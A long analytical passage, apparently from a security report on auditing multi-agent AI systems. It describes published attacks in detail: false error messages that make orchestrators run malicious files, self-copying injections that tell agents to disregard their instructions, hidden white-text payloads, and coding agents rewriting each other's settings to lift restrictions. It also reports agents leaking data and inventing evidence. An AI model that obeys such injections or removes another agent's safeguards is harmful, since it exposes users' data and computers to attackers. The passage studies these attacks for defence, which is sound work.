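An orchestrator can start agents that aren't on a fixed list, and how much this matters depends on where their permissions come from. If a sub-agent can receive only permissions its parent already has, starting it adds nothing to the pool and leaves the closure unchanged. In Claude Code, however, each custom sub-agent has a definition with its own permissions, so starting one may add a permission that no running agent had. If the set of definitions is fixed, an auditor can account for this by adding to the pool every agent that the running agents could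 start. If agents can write new definitions, the auditor also has to work out what they could write.

### A writer, a file and a reader

The older theory covers the transfer of information as well as rights. In 1979 Bishop and Snyder added separate rules to the take-grant model for information that moves without any transfer of rights. They called the transfer of a right *de jure* and the transfer of information alone *de facto*. Miller and Shapiro adapted their distinction between permission and authority from this pair.

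Take a writer that may read a customer database and write to a file, and a reader that may only read the file. There are no take or grant arrows anywhere, so under the *de jure* rules the reader will never gain a right to the database. The *de facto* rules give a different answer in two steps:

1. The writer can write to the file and the reader can read it, so the reader can receive information from the writer. This goes into the diagram as a dashed arrow from the reader to the writer, meaning "can read from".
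2. The reader can read from the writer and the writer can read the database, so a second dashed arrow runs from the reader to the database.

The reader can now learn what the database contains without having permission to open it. Dashed arrows are weaker than solid ones because the reader can't take or grant a right along them, and it learns nothing more once the writer stops writing. An auditor could draw all the arrows from a fixed list of permissions, but will miss the dashed ones by checking only who may open the database.

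In Miller and Shapiro's model, anyone who can work out a piece of data, such as a number, can have it, but having it gives no access to anything else. Passwords break this assumption when a service admits anyone who presents one, because an agent can then gain access by learning the password.

The text in the file may also be an instruction. If the reader follows it, the writer gains some control over the reader's permissions. So an auditor has to check each dashed arrow for both what the reader could learn and what the writer could get the reader to do. The older theory of information flow was mainly about the first.

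A formal check can easily miss this. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which a model writes code and a compiler checks it before it runs. Its example of a memory tool is a table of plain text entries. In one task the agent stores the time of a team meeting, and in a later task it looks up the entry and puts it in an e-mail to a colleague. The compiler checks that the entry is text and that the mail function receives text. If a second agent could write to the same table, it could determine what the e-mail said without having permission to send mail. The code would still pass, since the entries don't record who wrote them. The example has only one agent, so this isn't a mistake in the paper, but developers who reuse the tool for several agents would have to add a record of authorship.

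### Whether the reader obeys

A permission is either granted or not, but a model may follow a hostile message one time and ignore it the next. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran two models on the same software project, which contained API keys and other secrets. In part of the experiment the secrets were unprotected, so only the model's judgement could prevent a leak. They ran each of twelve legitimate tasks with each of ten hidden injections, and in eleven further tasks the user asked for secrets directly or posed as somebody entitled to them.

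| Model, secrets unprotected | Leaks in 120 trials with injections | Leaks in 11 malicious requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 3 | 8 |

The permissions were the same in both rows, so nobody could have predicted the difference from a list of permissions. The difference is clearest for the malicious requests. For the injections, the difference between three leaks and none could easily be due to chance. Zero leaks in 120 trials also doesn't mean that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never obeys an injection, because if the trials were independent, the result would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.5%.

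A static model cannot represent such a rate. The auditor can either include a rule that the reader does whatever the message demands, which overstates the danger from most messages, or omit the rule, which treats a small chance as zero. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and at a success rate of 2.5%, a hundred independent attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists a message once will probably resist a close copy, but an attacker can also learn from failures and change the wording.

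Spera leaves rules that fire only some of the time as an open problem, and notes that calculating their combined effect is harder when several depend on the same earlier event. Such dependence is normal when a group's agents all run on one model and read one file. A message that persuades the first agent will probably persuade the others too, so multiplying their individual rates would give the wrong probability that all of them are persuaded.

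### The case for a narrow boundary

Odersky and colleagues at EPFL developed TACIT, a system that removes this uncertainty for one kind of harm. Instead of calling its tools directly, the agent submits a short Scala program, which runs only if the compiler accepts it. The program can access files, network connections and similar resources only through capability tokens, and the compiler tracks which tokens each part of the program can use.

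Secret data arrives in a wrapper. The program may transform the contents only with functions that hold no tokens, which cannot write to a file, send anything over the network or print. The result is wrapped again. If the agent tries to print a secret, it sees only a placeholder, while the user sees the text on a separate channel. A trusted local model may read the contents, for example to summarise them, but its answer is also wrapped.

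With the wrapper in place, no secret appeared in the agent's output in any of the 131 trials per model. Both models also completed more tasks with the wrapper than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 83.3% to 99.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 from 88.3% to 90.0%. Odersky and colleagues designed these trials themselves, around the property they wanted to guarantee. They also tested the system on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the tool results an agent reads, and it blocked all but one attack.

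These results are a good reason to draw the boundary narrowly. The compiler's decision does not depend on which model wrote the program or what led the model to write it. As long as the compiler, the library and the local model work as intended, the guarantee also covers messages that nobody has thought of yet, which no number of trial attacks could establish.

Including persuasion would also make the check's answers less informative. If an auditor counted every message as complete control over its recipient, almost any group whose agents talk to each other would be judged able to do whatever its pooled permissions allow. The check would flag most useful teams, and owners would soon stop reading its warnings. The list also leaves out unlimited creation of agents, so that the answers remain computable.

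Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover hidden signals, such as an agent revealing one bit of a secret through how long a calculation takes. The compiler also can't control external programs that the agent starts, so protection there depends entirely on the list of permitted commands. They leave a full evaluation with several agents to future work, although they expect the approach to extend naturally. An outer agent would give a sub-agent some of its own tokens, and the compiler would reject any sub-agent code that needed more.

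That would limit the sub-agent's permissions but not necessarily its authority, because the sub-agent returns text to an outer agent that holds more tokens and may act on the text. Odersky and colleagues suggest that the channels between agents could be tokens too. This would control which agents can write to each other, which a pooled list does not record, but the recipient could still follow instructions in the text it receives.

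The design assumes that requests share no state, meaning the local model that reads secrets must not keep one request as context for the next. The compiler can't verify this, so the people who run the service have to ensure it. If the service did keep earlier requests, one agent's secrets could appear in its answer to another agent, and the type system would have no record of the connection.

Zhao and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the TACIT team, also acknowledge the limits of LACUNA. They consider it unavoidable that hostile text will influence the model, and try only to limit what that influence can achieve. The protection is only as tight as the permissions a developer grants, and it doesn't stop an attacker who gets the model to misuse a permission the task needs. On AgentDojo, 7 of 949 attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 949 with o4-mini. These rates are low, but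 every test had a single agent. In a group, an agent that borrows another's permission is misusing a legitimate one.

Two papers from one university and one framework by Spera are too few to show how common these exclusions are in the field, but they do show that there are reasons for them. A proof about what one agent's code can do does not establish what a team of agents can do.

### Injection as one added rule

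Spera says a static model can include injection, by treating it as a rule (S, T) added during the session. The paper on the telephone company defines such a rule as dangerous when the group can already reach the preconditions S and the results T include a forbidden effect. A gate checks each tool call before it runs and blocks those that match this description. Spera says that the gate stops all attacks that add a single rule, and that it is better than a filter for suspicious wording because rephrasing the injection does not change what the tool call does.

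The comparison with filters is partly right. A call to export all account data is the same call whether the injected text was polite, urgent or in Finnish. But Spera's definition of a dangerous rule is too narrow, because it covers only rules that produce a forbidden effect directly. In the repaired telephone example, the billing agent could reach the billing history but not payment data, and the two together led to the bulk export. Suppose an injection gets the payment agent to copy card details into case notes that the billing agent reads. This adds the rule

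({look up the customer}, {read payment data})

Reading payment data is not forbidden, so the gate allows the call. Both preconditions of the old rule h6 are then met, and the export becomes possible. The gate would stop the copying if it recomputed the whole closure with the new rule included and checked the result for forbidden effects. Spera's main paper already describes this remedy.

An attack may also add several rules that are each harmless alone. Spera states that it is easy to compute whether one injected rule can make a system unsafe, but that the problem is NP-hard for two or more, and so unlikely to have an efficient solution. The paper proves neither claim, and the second cannot be right for exactly two rules drawn from a list of manageable length. For the telephone company's twelve capabilities, there are 792 possible rules with one or two preconditions and one result. These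 form 313,236 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. The number of combinations becomes unmanageable only as more rules are allowed, with about 2.6 trillion ways to choose five.

An auditor can often avoid searching through combinations of rules by testing the system with every plausible rule added at once. Adding rules never makes a closure smaller, so if the system is safe with all of them, it is safe with any selection of them. If it isn't safe, some combination is dangerous, though finding the smallest one may take a long time. A gate that checks calls at runtime has to keep a record of the rules it has already allowed. If it compares each call only with the original list, an attacker can build an attack from calls that all pass.

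All of this assumes that the gate has accurate information about a call's preconditions and effects. For a tool that does only one thing, such as the bulk export, the tool's name is enough to determine them. The effect of writing to the case notes depends on the note's content and who will read it, and a tool that runs commands can do almost anything the machine allows. Spera's argument relies on the set of capabilities "inferred" from a call, but does not explain how the gate would infer it. For a message to another agent, the gate would have to predict what the recipient will do, which is again uncertain because the recipient may not obey the message.

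Even a gate with a complete and accurate record of effects would miss borrowed permissions. When the billing agent issues a refund that a stranger requested through the mail agent, the preconditions hold and the effect is permitted. Spera writes that an adversary whose call satisfies a safe precondition "is not attacking at all", but this call is still wrong. To detect the problem, the gate would need a record of where the request came from.

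## Tracing instructions that pass between agents

A record of where a request came from helps only if every agent that passes on the request also passes on the record. Agents often summarise a text, turn it into a task or answer a question about it instead of forwarding it unchanged, and the new version appears under the name of the agent that wrote it. To find out whether a stranger can get a refund issued, for example, an auditor therefore has to find the channels between the agents and follow a request along them, checking at each step what the next agent can still tell about who made the request.

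### Finding the channels

A search for channels between agents can start by listing everything each agent writes and everything it reads. A channel exists wherever one agent reads something another writes. A group of six agents has 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs to check. Messages sent with a messaging tool are easy to find, but results returned to an orchestrator, error messages and comments on a web page count too.

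The auditor should also list whatever can start an agent. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes an example from the public code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. One agent there sorted pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, and had tools only for reading, labelling and commenting on them. A more powerful agent was meant only for the project's maintainers, who called it by writing a comment that began with its name. The sorting agent had no tool for calling the powerful agent, but it could write comments, and a program watched the comments for that name to start the powerful agent.

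*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) compares groups whose agents take turns in a fixed order with groups in which an orchestrator picks the next agent, with or without a separate task ledger. In all of them, each agent sees part of what the others have done, so an auditor can't assume that an agent reads only the messages addressed to it. The paper also distinguishes the content that agents produce from metadata such as status reports and error messages. The orchestrator uses the metadata to decide what happens next, so an owner who inspects only the content leaves those decisions open to manipulation.

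A message sent through any of these channels can let one agent decide how another uses a tool. The first agent can then use the second agent's permissions, even though neither agent's own permissions have changed.

### From a letter to a refund

Suppose an orchestrator stands between the mail agent and the billing agent. One sentence in a customer's letter falsely claims that the company has approved a $400 refund and should pay it into a new account.

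| Text | Apparent author | What the next reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| The letter, with its claim of an approved refund | the customer | nothing yet |
| A summary: refund approved, payment outstanding | the mail agent | that only the customer claims there was an approval |
| A task: pay $400 into this account | the orchestrator | that the matter began with a letter from outside |
| A call to the refund tool | the billing agent | that anyone else chose the sum and the account |

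Each agent has a reason to act on what it receives. The mail agent's job is to shorten letters, and a summary tends to drop phrases like "the customer claims that". The orchestrator has not read the letter and relies on such reports to learn what remains to be done. The billing agent's standing instructions tell it to carry out the orchestrator's tasks. The mail agent only had to repeat the claim as a fact, not obey an instruction, because the claim became an instruction only when the orchestrator turned it into a task.

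A log of the messages would not reveal the problem. Ji and colleagues, who count instructions between agents as an attack route in its own right, write a message as (a₁, a₂, msg), meaning the sender, the recipient and the text. In this case the log would contain

(mail, orchestrator, m₁) and (orchestrator, billing, m₂).

Both entries are correct, but the customer appears in neither. To find him, the auditor has to trace m₂ back to m₁ and m₁ back to the letter, and the wording may have changed at each step.

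Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes how an instruction's origin was lost on an internal platform where more than a hundred agents, each acting for a human user, exchanged messages and posted in a forum. The attacker told one agent that it was another agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about that agent's setup and report back. The intermediary wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the message. Over five messages, the target gave it its user's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation, which the intermediary sent to the attacker. The rewriting removed every trace of the attacker from the request and made it more convincing. Microsoft Research doesn't compare this attack with one that asks the target directly, so the test doesn't measure how much the disguise helped.

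Warnings can disappear in the same way as names. In several experiments by Triedman and colleagues, a coding agent recognised that its code was malicious and put warnings in it. But it told the orchestrator only that it had succeeded, and the orchestrator then ordered it to run the code.

### Why the receiver complies

Triedman and colleagues exploited how orchestrators respond to errors. In the basic version of their attack, a user asks the group to show the contents of a file. The file contains a false error message saying that the file can be opened only by running it as a program. The agent that reads files returns this message to the orchestrator. The orchestrator is supposed to work around errors, so it tells another agent to run the file, and the program in it gives the attacker control of the user's computer.

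The researchers tested three frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with four OpenAI and Google models from 2024. In the main version of the attack, a web page caused the agents to download the file first. They tried three error messages and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. They altered the agent that executes code so that it recorded a success instead of running the attack. Averaged over the models, the attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs, depending on the orchestrator. Three older injection texts, used as a baseline, succeeded in at most 1%.

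The averages may be unreliable. The paper gives an average of 58% for the AutoGen groups that take turns in a fixed order, but the results for the four models range from 60% to 100%, so the average must be at least 60%. The results for each model are safer to use because they appear twice in the paper and match. The table compares them with a second baseline, in which the user openly asked the group to run the malicious code.

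| Model | Refused the open request | Ran the code on the open request | Ran the code in the web attack, by orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 0% | 58–90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 6% | 43–100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 37% | 14–88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 41% | 2–60% |

GPT-4o never ran the code when the user asked for it, but ran it in most of the web attacks. This is good evidence that a refusal in one setting doesn't carry over to another. The Gemini models never refused the user's request, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the attack often worked no better than simply asking.

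Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) compared the routes more directly in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. They tried three ways of getting 18 models, the newest from July 2025, to install malware. In the direct test, a user sent the instruction to an agent that could run commands. In the document test, the instruction was hidden as tiny white text on a white background in a document that the agent would look up. In the peer test, one agent read the document but could only write to a second agent, which could run commands. They tried six versions of the text on each model, up to three times each.

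The malware ran on 17 of the 18 models in the direct test, on 15 in the document test and on all 18 in the peer test. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. The percentages (94.4%, 83.3% and 100%) are the shares of models that gave in at least once, so they don't measure how often attempts succeeded. A model that gives in to one attempt in ten would still be counted as vulnerable about 85% of the time after 18 independent attempts. It is more informative to look at the most effective single text, which worked on about 78% of the models in the document test, corresponding to 14 of 18, and on all of them in the peer test.

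The conclusion about trust also rests on few models. Llama 4 was the only one that refused the user and then obeyed a peer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused the hidden text and obeyed a peer, but they had also obeyed the user.

Trust in peers could explain this result, but so could the difference in the text that reached the model. In the direct test, the command came with demands for immediate execution or instructions to ignore prior knowledge. In the peer test, the agent reading the document passed on only the command, and the recipient's sole job was to carry out whatever that agent sent. Llama 4 may have refused the user because the pushy wording made the attack recognizable, and obeyed the peer because that wording was gone. Sending the bare command from a user to an agent with the same job would separate the two explanations.

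Of the 17 models that ran the malware for a user, five did so after identifying it as malicious. Lupinacci and colleagues think that models treat access to a tool as permission to use it. If so, an agent whose only task is to run commands for others is poorly suited to refusing them.

An agent that hesitates may ask its peers for confirmation, and an attacker can arrange for them to give it. Microsoft Research registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each told targets about the same invented audit and named the other two as witnesses. Many targets complied, including one that handed over summaries of its private conversations after all three contacted it within eight seconds. Others refused, and one replied that agreement among several agents did not establish their authority.

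### Refusals that fail and refusals that hold

A group can carry out an action that one of its members has refused. In one AutoGen run by Triedman and colleagues, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote one, with a comment that it was dangerous and nobody should execute it, and a third agent executed it. In a CrewAI run, the agent that executes code noted that running the file could be a security risk and ran a harmless imitation instead. The imitation didn't show what was in the file, so the agent read the file again and got the same false error. The manager then ordered the group to run the real file.

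The researchers picked these individual cases from their logs and don't report how often a refusal failed. The cases still show why an auditor shouldn't assume that an instruction's route ends at a refusal. The orchestrator may treat the refusal as a failed step and look for another way to finish the task.

Sometimes the extra agent stops the attack. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated their tests on three models with a tool meant only to check whether another computer responds. In the direct and document tests, all three models passed the tool an address with the attacker's command attached, and the tool ran the command. In the peer test, all three took only the address from the message, so the attack failed. The attack succeeded against the same models in every test when the tool was a file-search program with a built-in option for running commands.

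Rewriting a message can remove a hostile instruction as well as its author's name. Whether the instruction is removed depends on what the next agent needs for its job. An agent that needs only an address has a reason to discard everything else, including the instruction.

### How far one instruction can travel

In a long chain of agents, the attacker has to get the instruction through several rewritings. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) solves this with a text that includes an order for each agent to repeat it. The text also contains an order for agents to disregard their own instructions, tasks assigned according to their tools, and a space where they can collect data for the agents after them.

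The experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are now outdated, but the design is still useful. The first agent read a web page, a PDF or an e-mail, and later agents planned, summarised, edited and wrote. Lee and Tiwari compared the self-copying text with simpler text that only told the first agent to pass on a particular instruction. They also varied how much the agents could read, from the full message history to only part of what earlier agents had written.

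When all agents saw the complete history, self-copying helped in most attacks meant to put a scam, a malicious link or false content into the final answer. The success rate was about 14% higher with GPT-4o and roughly three times as high with GPT-3.5. When agents saw only part of the history, the self-copying text did about 20% worse than it had with the complete history, and the simpler text rarely got past the second agent.

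Suppose each agent in a chain reads only the output of the one before it. If an instruction survives each handover with probability p, independently of the others, it survives k handovers with probability pᵏ. When p is 80%, the instruction has about a 41% chance of surviving four handovers. Shared history removes much of this protection, because later agents can still read the instruction even if an earlier one doesn't repeat it.

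Data theft comes closest to the combination of permissions described earlier. It required one agent that read the hostile text, a second that could open a file of customer records, and a third that could write the code to send them out. In larger groups, simpler text that did not copy itself did about 8% better on average at this task. Lee and Tiwari suspect that repeating the whole text made a complicated job harder.

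They also simulated a town of up to fifty agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one agent whose instructions the researchers had replaced. On average, all ten agents in the smallest town carried the text after 4.7 turns, and all fifty in the largest after about eleven. Lee and Tiwari take this as a sign that the attack spreads more efficiently in larger groups, but the time would grow more slowly than the population even if larger groups were no easier to infect. If every agent talks to one other in each turn, the number of carriers can at most double, so ten agents need at least four turns and fifty need at least six. The spread depended on a trick that made agents rate the text as an important memory. Without it, the number of carriers soon fell to zero.

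Microsoft Research tested a self-forwarding message on its platform, whose agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of GPT-5. The message, presented as a game, contained instructions for each recipient to send its user's wallet data to the attacker and pass the instructions to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had caused over a hundred language model calls, which the platform charged to the victims.

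Each agent in this chain gave away data it could already read, so none needed another's permissions. The group let the attacker write to one agent and receive data from six, without having to know about the other five. This was one staged test on a small part of the platform, so it provides little evidence of how often such a message would stop spreading.

False claims also spread between agents. In another test on the platform, the attacker persuaded one agent to post an accusation of suspicious behaviour against another and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented further evidence. Nothing in the activity led back to the attacker, and the accusing agent's owner had not approved the post.

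### A public agent that could call a private one

In the Google repository, the barrier between the two agents was a check on who had written a comment. Only accounts with a recognised role in the project could call the powerful agent. The sorting agent posted from a collaborator account that the maintainers had set up for it, so the check accepted anything the agent wrote.

Lisichkin, who works for the security company Pillar Security, built a copy of this arrangement and put an injection into the description of a pull request. At first the model ignored it. He then studied the rules the sorting agent had to follow and presented the call to the powerful agent as a normal step under them. The sorting agent posted the comment, and the powerful agent started running with his instructions.

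The second agent's capabilities were not obvious from its settings. The maintainers meant to restrict it to a limited set of GitHub functions, but they had left out the setting that would have blocked other tools, so it could run any command. Its access token for the repository did not let it change code, but did let it write to issues and pull requests. This included editing other people's comments and approving changes in the name of GitHub's automation account. In his copy, Lisichkin used the token to fake a complete review of a malicious change, with a maintainer apparently asking for the review and the agent approving the result.

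Google accepted the report in June 2026 and hardened the repository. It paid no reward because the attack depended on deceiving a maintainer into merging the change. That is a fair description, though the faked review was meant to deceive the maintainer.

A few days after the discovery, the project added two more agents with the same weakness. The first analysed issues from outsiders, and the second wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted account asked. Since the first agent also posted from the collaborator account, which the second trusted, an outsider could use it to call the second. The second agent could run only two programs, but an attacker could make both do far more than the maintainers intended. Its environment also contained the collaborator account's long-lived token and a key to Google's cloud. Lisichkin demonstrated the theft of the token, but he couldn't tell from outside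 how much access either credential gave.

Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production environment. The weakness was in a live repository, and another researcher had already made the real sorting agent post text of his choice. But Lisichkin demonstrated the step from one agent to the other in his own copy of the repository, and he reports no compromise of Google's. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the case as *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), and the word "attack" could give the impression that somebody was harmed. According to the entry's AI-generated summary, Google deleted the vulnerable workflows.

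Lisichkin's work and the experiments by Lupinacci, Triedman, Lee and their colleagues were demonstrations. Microsoft Research used a platform that was already running, but its own staff played the attacker. These studies show that the routes exist, but not how often criminals use them. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) cites a count of at least 21 documented attacks that went through four or more of seven stages. That count is based on stages rather than agents, so we can't tell from it how many of those attacks crossed from one agent to another.

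### Whether newer models resist better

A more capable model may be better at both noticing an attack and carrying it out. Lee and Tiwari saw both tendencies in 2024. When attacks with the self-copying text failed, GPT-4o ignored the text in 66% of cases. GPT-3.5 ignored it in only 9% and more often did nothing useful or made an error. Yet GPT-3.5 withstood more attacks overall, apparently because it was worse at following the attacker's instructions. Triedman and colleagues also found that attacks to steal data on CrewAI succeeded more often when the orchestrator ran on GPT-4o than on the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

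Results for later models are mixed. Microsoft reports that in a simulated marketplace, injections worked well against GPT-4o and two small open models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. It contrasts this with the network of agents, where even GPT-5 struggled. Because both the model and the setting differ, the comparison doesn't establish that models that are safe alone become vulnerable in networks. Separating the two effects would require testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the network or GPT-5 in the marketplace.

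Both of those models date from 2025. *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, published in September 2026, reports a success rate of 31.2% across 14 attack routes in a system of six agents, before any defences were added. This is lower than most of the figures from 2024 and 2025, but it averages over different attacks on a different system, so the difference can't be attributed to better models. Measuring progress would require running the earlier attacks, unchanged, on newer models in the same frameworks, and then letting an attacker adapt them. Adapting them matters because a model in Lisichkin's test followed one wording after ignoring another.

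The agents on Microsoft Research's platform became more resistant in one respect without a change of model. After the attacks set off a discussion, one agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became a popular post. Other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. The forum spread both the false accusation and the habit of refusing, but Microsoft Research gives no rates for either.

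### Prompt injection with more steps

Much of this is ordinary prompt injection with more steps. Every attack described here begins when a model treats someone else's text as an instruction or a fact. A single agent that read outside text and held all the permissions would be exposed in the same way, and the attack would have to get through fewer handovers.

The attack by Triedman and colleagues is an indirect injection as Greshake and colleagues define it, because its false error message is an instruction planted in outside text. Triedman and colleagues reject this comparison and call their attack a new kind, because it targets the coordination between agents and succeeds where older injections fail. But it may have worked better than the older injections because its wording suited the task. To show that the coordination made the difference, they would have had to give the same message to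 a single agent that could both read and run files.

Lupinacci and colleagues come closer to that comparison. Their document test gave one agent both abilities, and their peer test divided them between two agents. Dividing the abilities did not reduce the number of models that failed, which rose from 15 in the document test to 18 in the peer test. The increase may be chance. If each of the three models whose results changed had been equally likely to change in either direction, all three would have changed in the same direction one time in four. The lack of any protection is the more important result, because owners divide permissions to protect the system.

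The Google case shows most clearly how a second agent can help an outsider get past a check. The check would have rejected the outsider's comment if he had called the powerful agent from his own account, but it let the same words through when the sorting agent posted them for him. An auditor who tested only the powerful agent's defences against outsiders would have found nothing wrong.

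## Tracing memory, files and settings that agents share

An agent can also influence another without sending it a message, by changing a file that the other will use later. The message log from the refund example would not record this. To connect the two agents, an auditor would have to know that one wrote to the file on Monday and the other read it on Thursday. The auditor therefore starts from the memory, files and settings that agents share, and finds out who can change each one, who uses it and what a change would do.

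### Listing what agents can leave for each other

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, survey 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on records from earlier sessions. They look beyond what developers usually call memory. Their definition of persistent state also covers task lists, permissions, credentials, records of who did what, and the conditions that start an agent. They ask six questions about each item:

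1. What allows it to influence an action?
2. Which users, tasks and agents may use it?
3. Can anyone revise or lock it, and does it expire?
4. Where did it come from, and what has changed it since?
5. Can the owner undo it, along with the decisions based on it?
6. Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act?

If a team's shared notes contain a password for the billing system, every agent that can open the notes can use the password, even if the owner meant it for only one of them. The notes may not record who added it. Deleting it from the notes later doesn't remove it from an agent that has already copied it or reverse any payments made with it.

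For a group, the auditor also has to ask which agents can make a change, and there are often more than the owner expects. A coding agent can usually write anywhere in the project folder, because its job is to edit files, and that folder may contain another coding agent's settings. A service the owner set up for another purpose also counts as shared state, and belongs on the list, if agents can leave anything there that other agents can see.

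Ding and colleagues find that the literature deals more with storing and retrieving such records than with controlling, correcting or withdrawing them. They classified the works themselves and don't claim to have found all of them, so their finding is a rough impression of the field. It suggests that an auditor will find more tools for building a shared memory than for checking one.

### Data, instructions, settings and code

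The auditor can then sort the list by how a change to each item would affect the next agent. Claude Code has examples of all four kinds.

| Kind | Example in Claude Code | What a change can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Data | a report or a note about a task | what the next agent knows |
| Instructions | the project's instruction file | what the next agent tries to do |
| Settings | the file that determines which commands need the user's approval | what the software lets the next agent do |
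| Code | a hook, which is a command that the program runs at a fixed point, such as before each prompt | what the computer does, whatever the model decides |

A model may act on any text it reads, so data and instructions are not clearly separate. But a change to either one leaves the next agent's permissions the same.

Ordinary software reads the settings file and enforces its contents, so a change takes effect whether or not the next model is persuaded. If a new entry allows an agent to run commands without asking for approval, the group's permissions have grown.

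Code can add even more, because a script runs with the permissions of the process that starts it. This is often the user's own account, to which the restrictions on an agent's tools don't apply. Suppose agent a may only edit files in one folder and agent b may only read them, but the computer runs a script from that folder whenever b starts. Let P(a) and P(b) be the agents' permissions and P(u) those of the user's account. By changing the script, a can give the group access to everything in

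P(a) ∪ P(b) ∪ P(u),

although a list of the agents' permissions doesn't include P(u). If the script runs inside a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to the rest of the computer, the sandbox's permissions take the place of P(u).

A file's kind can depend on which program reads it. Claude Code's settings file sets permissions for Claude Code, but for another coding agent it is just text in the project. Some entries are also of two kinds at once. An entry that names an external tool server is a setting, but it also determines what code runs if the program starts that server. An auditor should therefore classify each combination of file and reader, and choose the more dangerous kind when in doubt.

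*Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, from OWASP, a non-profit that issues security guidance for software developers, draws a similar distinction between memory files, hooks and local configuration. It argues that developers see all of these as conveniences, although they are part of the environment that the agent trusts.

A change can also take effect later, when an agent with more rights than the writer reads it. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, compares this to PowerShell, a command-line program that runs the user's profile script whenever it starts. The script runs with the same rights as that PowerShell session. If a program with few rights changes the script, the change runs with administrator rights once somebody starts PowerShell as an administrator. Kaplan calls this delayed elevation. With agents, days may pass between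 the change and its effect, so a test that ends with the writer's session would miss it. Stored text also has another chance to work each time an agent reads it.

### Coding agents that change each other's settings

Many developers use two coding agents on the same project, for example to have one check the other's work. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger published on Embrace The Red in September 2025, describes how one agent can "free" the other. In his scenario, an indirect prompt injection takes over GitHub Copilot, which can write files without asking the user. Copilot adds a malicious tool server to Claude Code's configuration. When the developer next uses Claude Code, it loads the new configuration and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code can then change Copilot's configuration.

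Rehberger had already found that several coding agents could overwrite their own settings. Some vendors responded by requiring the user's permission for this, but the protection didn't cover the settings of other vendors' agents. He reported the Copilot demonstration to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Microsoft's security team didn't consider it severe enough to fix immediately, though Embrace The Red adds that the team might look into better protection. The attack lets an outsider run code on the developer's computer. It requires a successful injection and a developer who uses both agents on the same files, though using two agents is common enough.

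In March 2026 David Kaplan of Origin tried the same idea with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He learned of Rehberger's work only after writing up his own. By then both agents generally refused direct requests to weaken their own settings, although a slightly older version of Codex had still complied. But each agent would weaken the other's settings. It treated its own settings as sensitive and the other agent's as an ordinary project file.

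Whether the agents refused depended on how much of the plan they saw. Both noticed that something was wrong when Kaplan put both requests in one file, but complied when each saw only the request concerning the other. A check that looks at one agent's context at a time would have the same weakness, because neither context contains the whole attack.

The sandbox around Codex didn't prevent this either. Sandboxes often make an agent's own settings read-only but leave the rest of the project writable, because a coding agent needs to edit project files. The other agent's settings are in the writable part, so Codex can change them without leaving the sandbox.

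Preventing each agent from changing its own settings gives less complete protection as the group grows. If n agents each keep one settings file in a shared project folder, there are n² combinations of an agent and a file it might change. This protection blocks n of them and leaves n(n − 1) open. With two agents, two of four combinations remain open, and with five agents, 20 of 25. Both Claude Code and Codex let an administrator define some settings outside the project, where project files can't override them. But someone has to configure this separately for each agent, and Kaplan points out that neither product is set up this way by default.

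This is a clear case of group gain, since neither agent would remove its own restrictions but together they can remove both sets. Neither Rehberger nor Kaplan reports how many attempts he made or how many failed. This omission matters less here than in tests of messages, because one success changes an agent's permissions for every later session until somebody notices. The products have probably changed since, so an auditor would have to repeat the test on the versions in use.

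### What sub-agents inherit

When an agent starts a sub-agent, it has to give it something to work from, and the simplest solution is to copy everything. Cai and colleagues studied the consequences in OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for personal agents. They distinguish session-based sub-agents, which hold a continuing conversation, from task-oriented ones, which do one job from a prepared prompt. In OpenClaw, a session-based sub-agent b starts with a copy of its parent a's memory. If m stands for an agent's memory, this means

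m(b) = m(a).

Any hostile text in m(a) is then also in m(b). If b starts further sub-agents in the same way, they also receive the text, so a single injection into the main agent reaches all of them. A task-oriented sub-agent receives the text only if the prepared prompt contains it.

Cai and colleagues demonstrated this with a harmless rule. They told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn", and then started a sub-agent whose only task was to tell jokes about history. They then changed the file and sent the sub-agent a message containing the word, and it read out the new contents. They conclude that inheritance is "live", meaning that it continues after the sub-agent has started. The test doesn't establish this, because a sub-agent that had copied the rule only once, at the start, would also have opened the file and found the new text.

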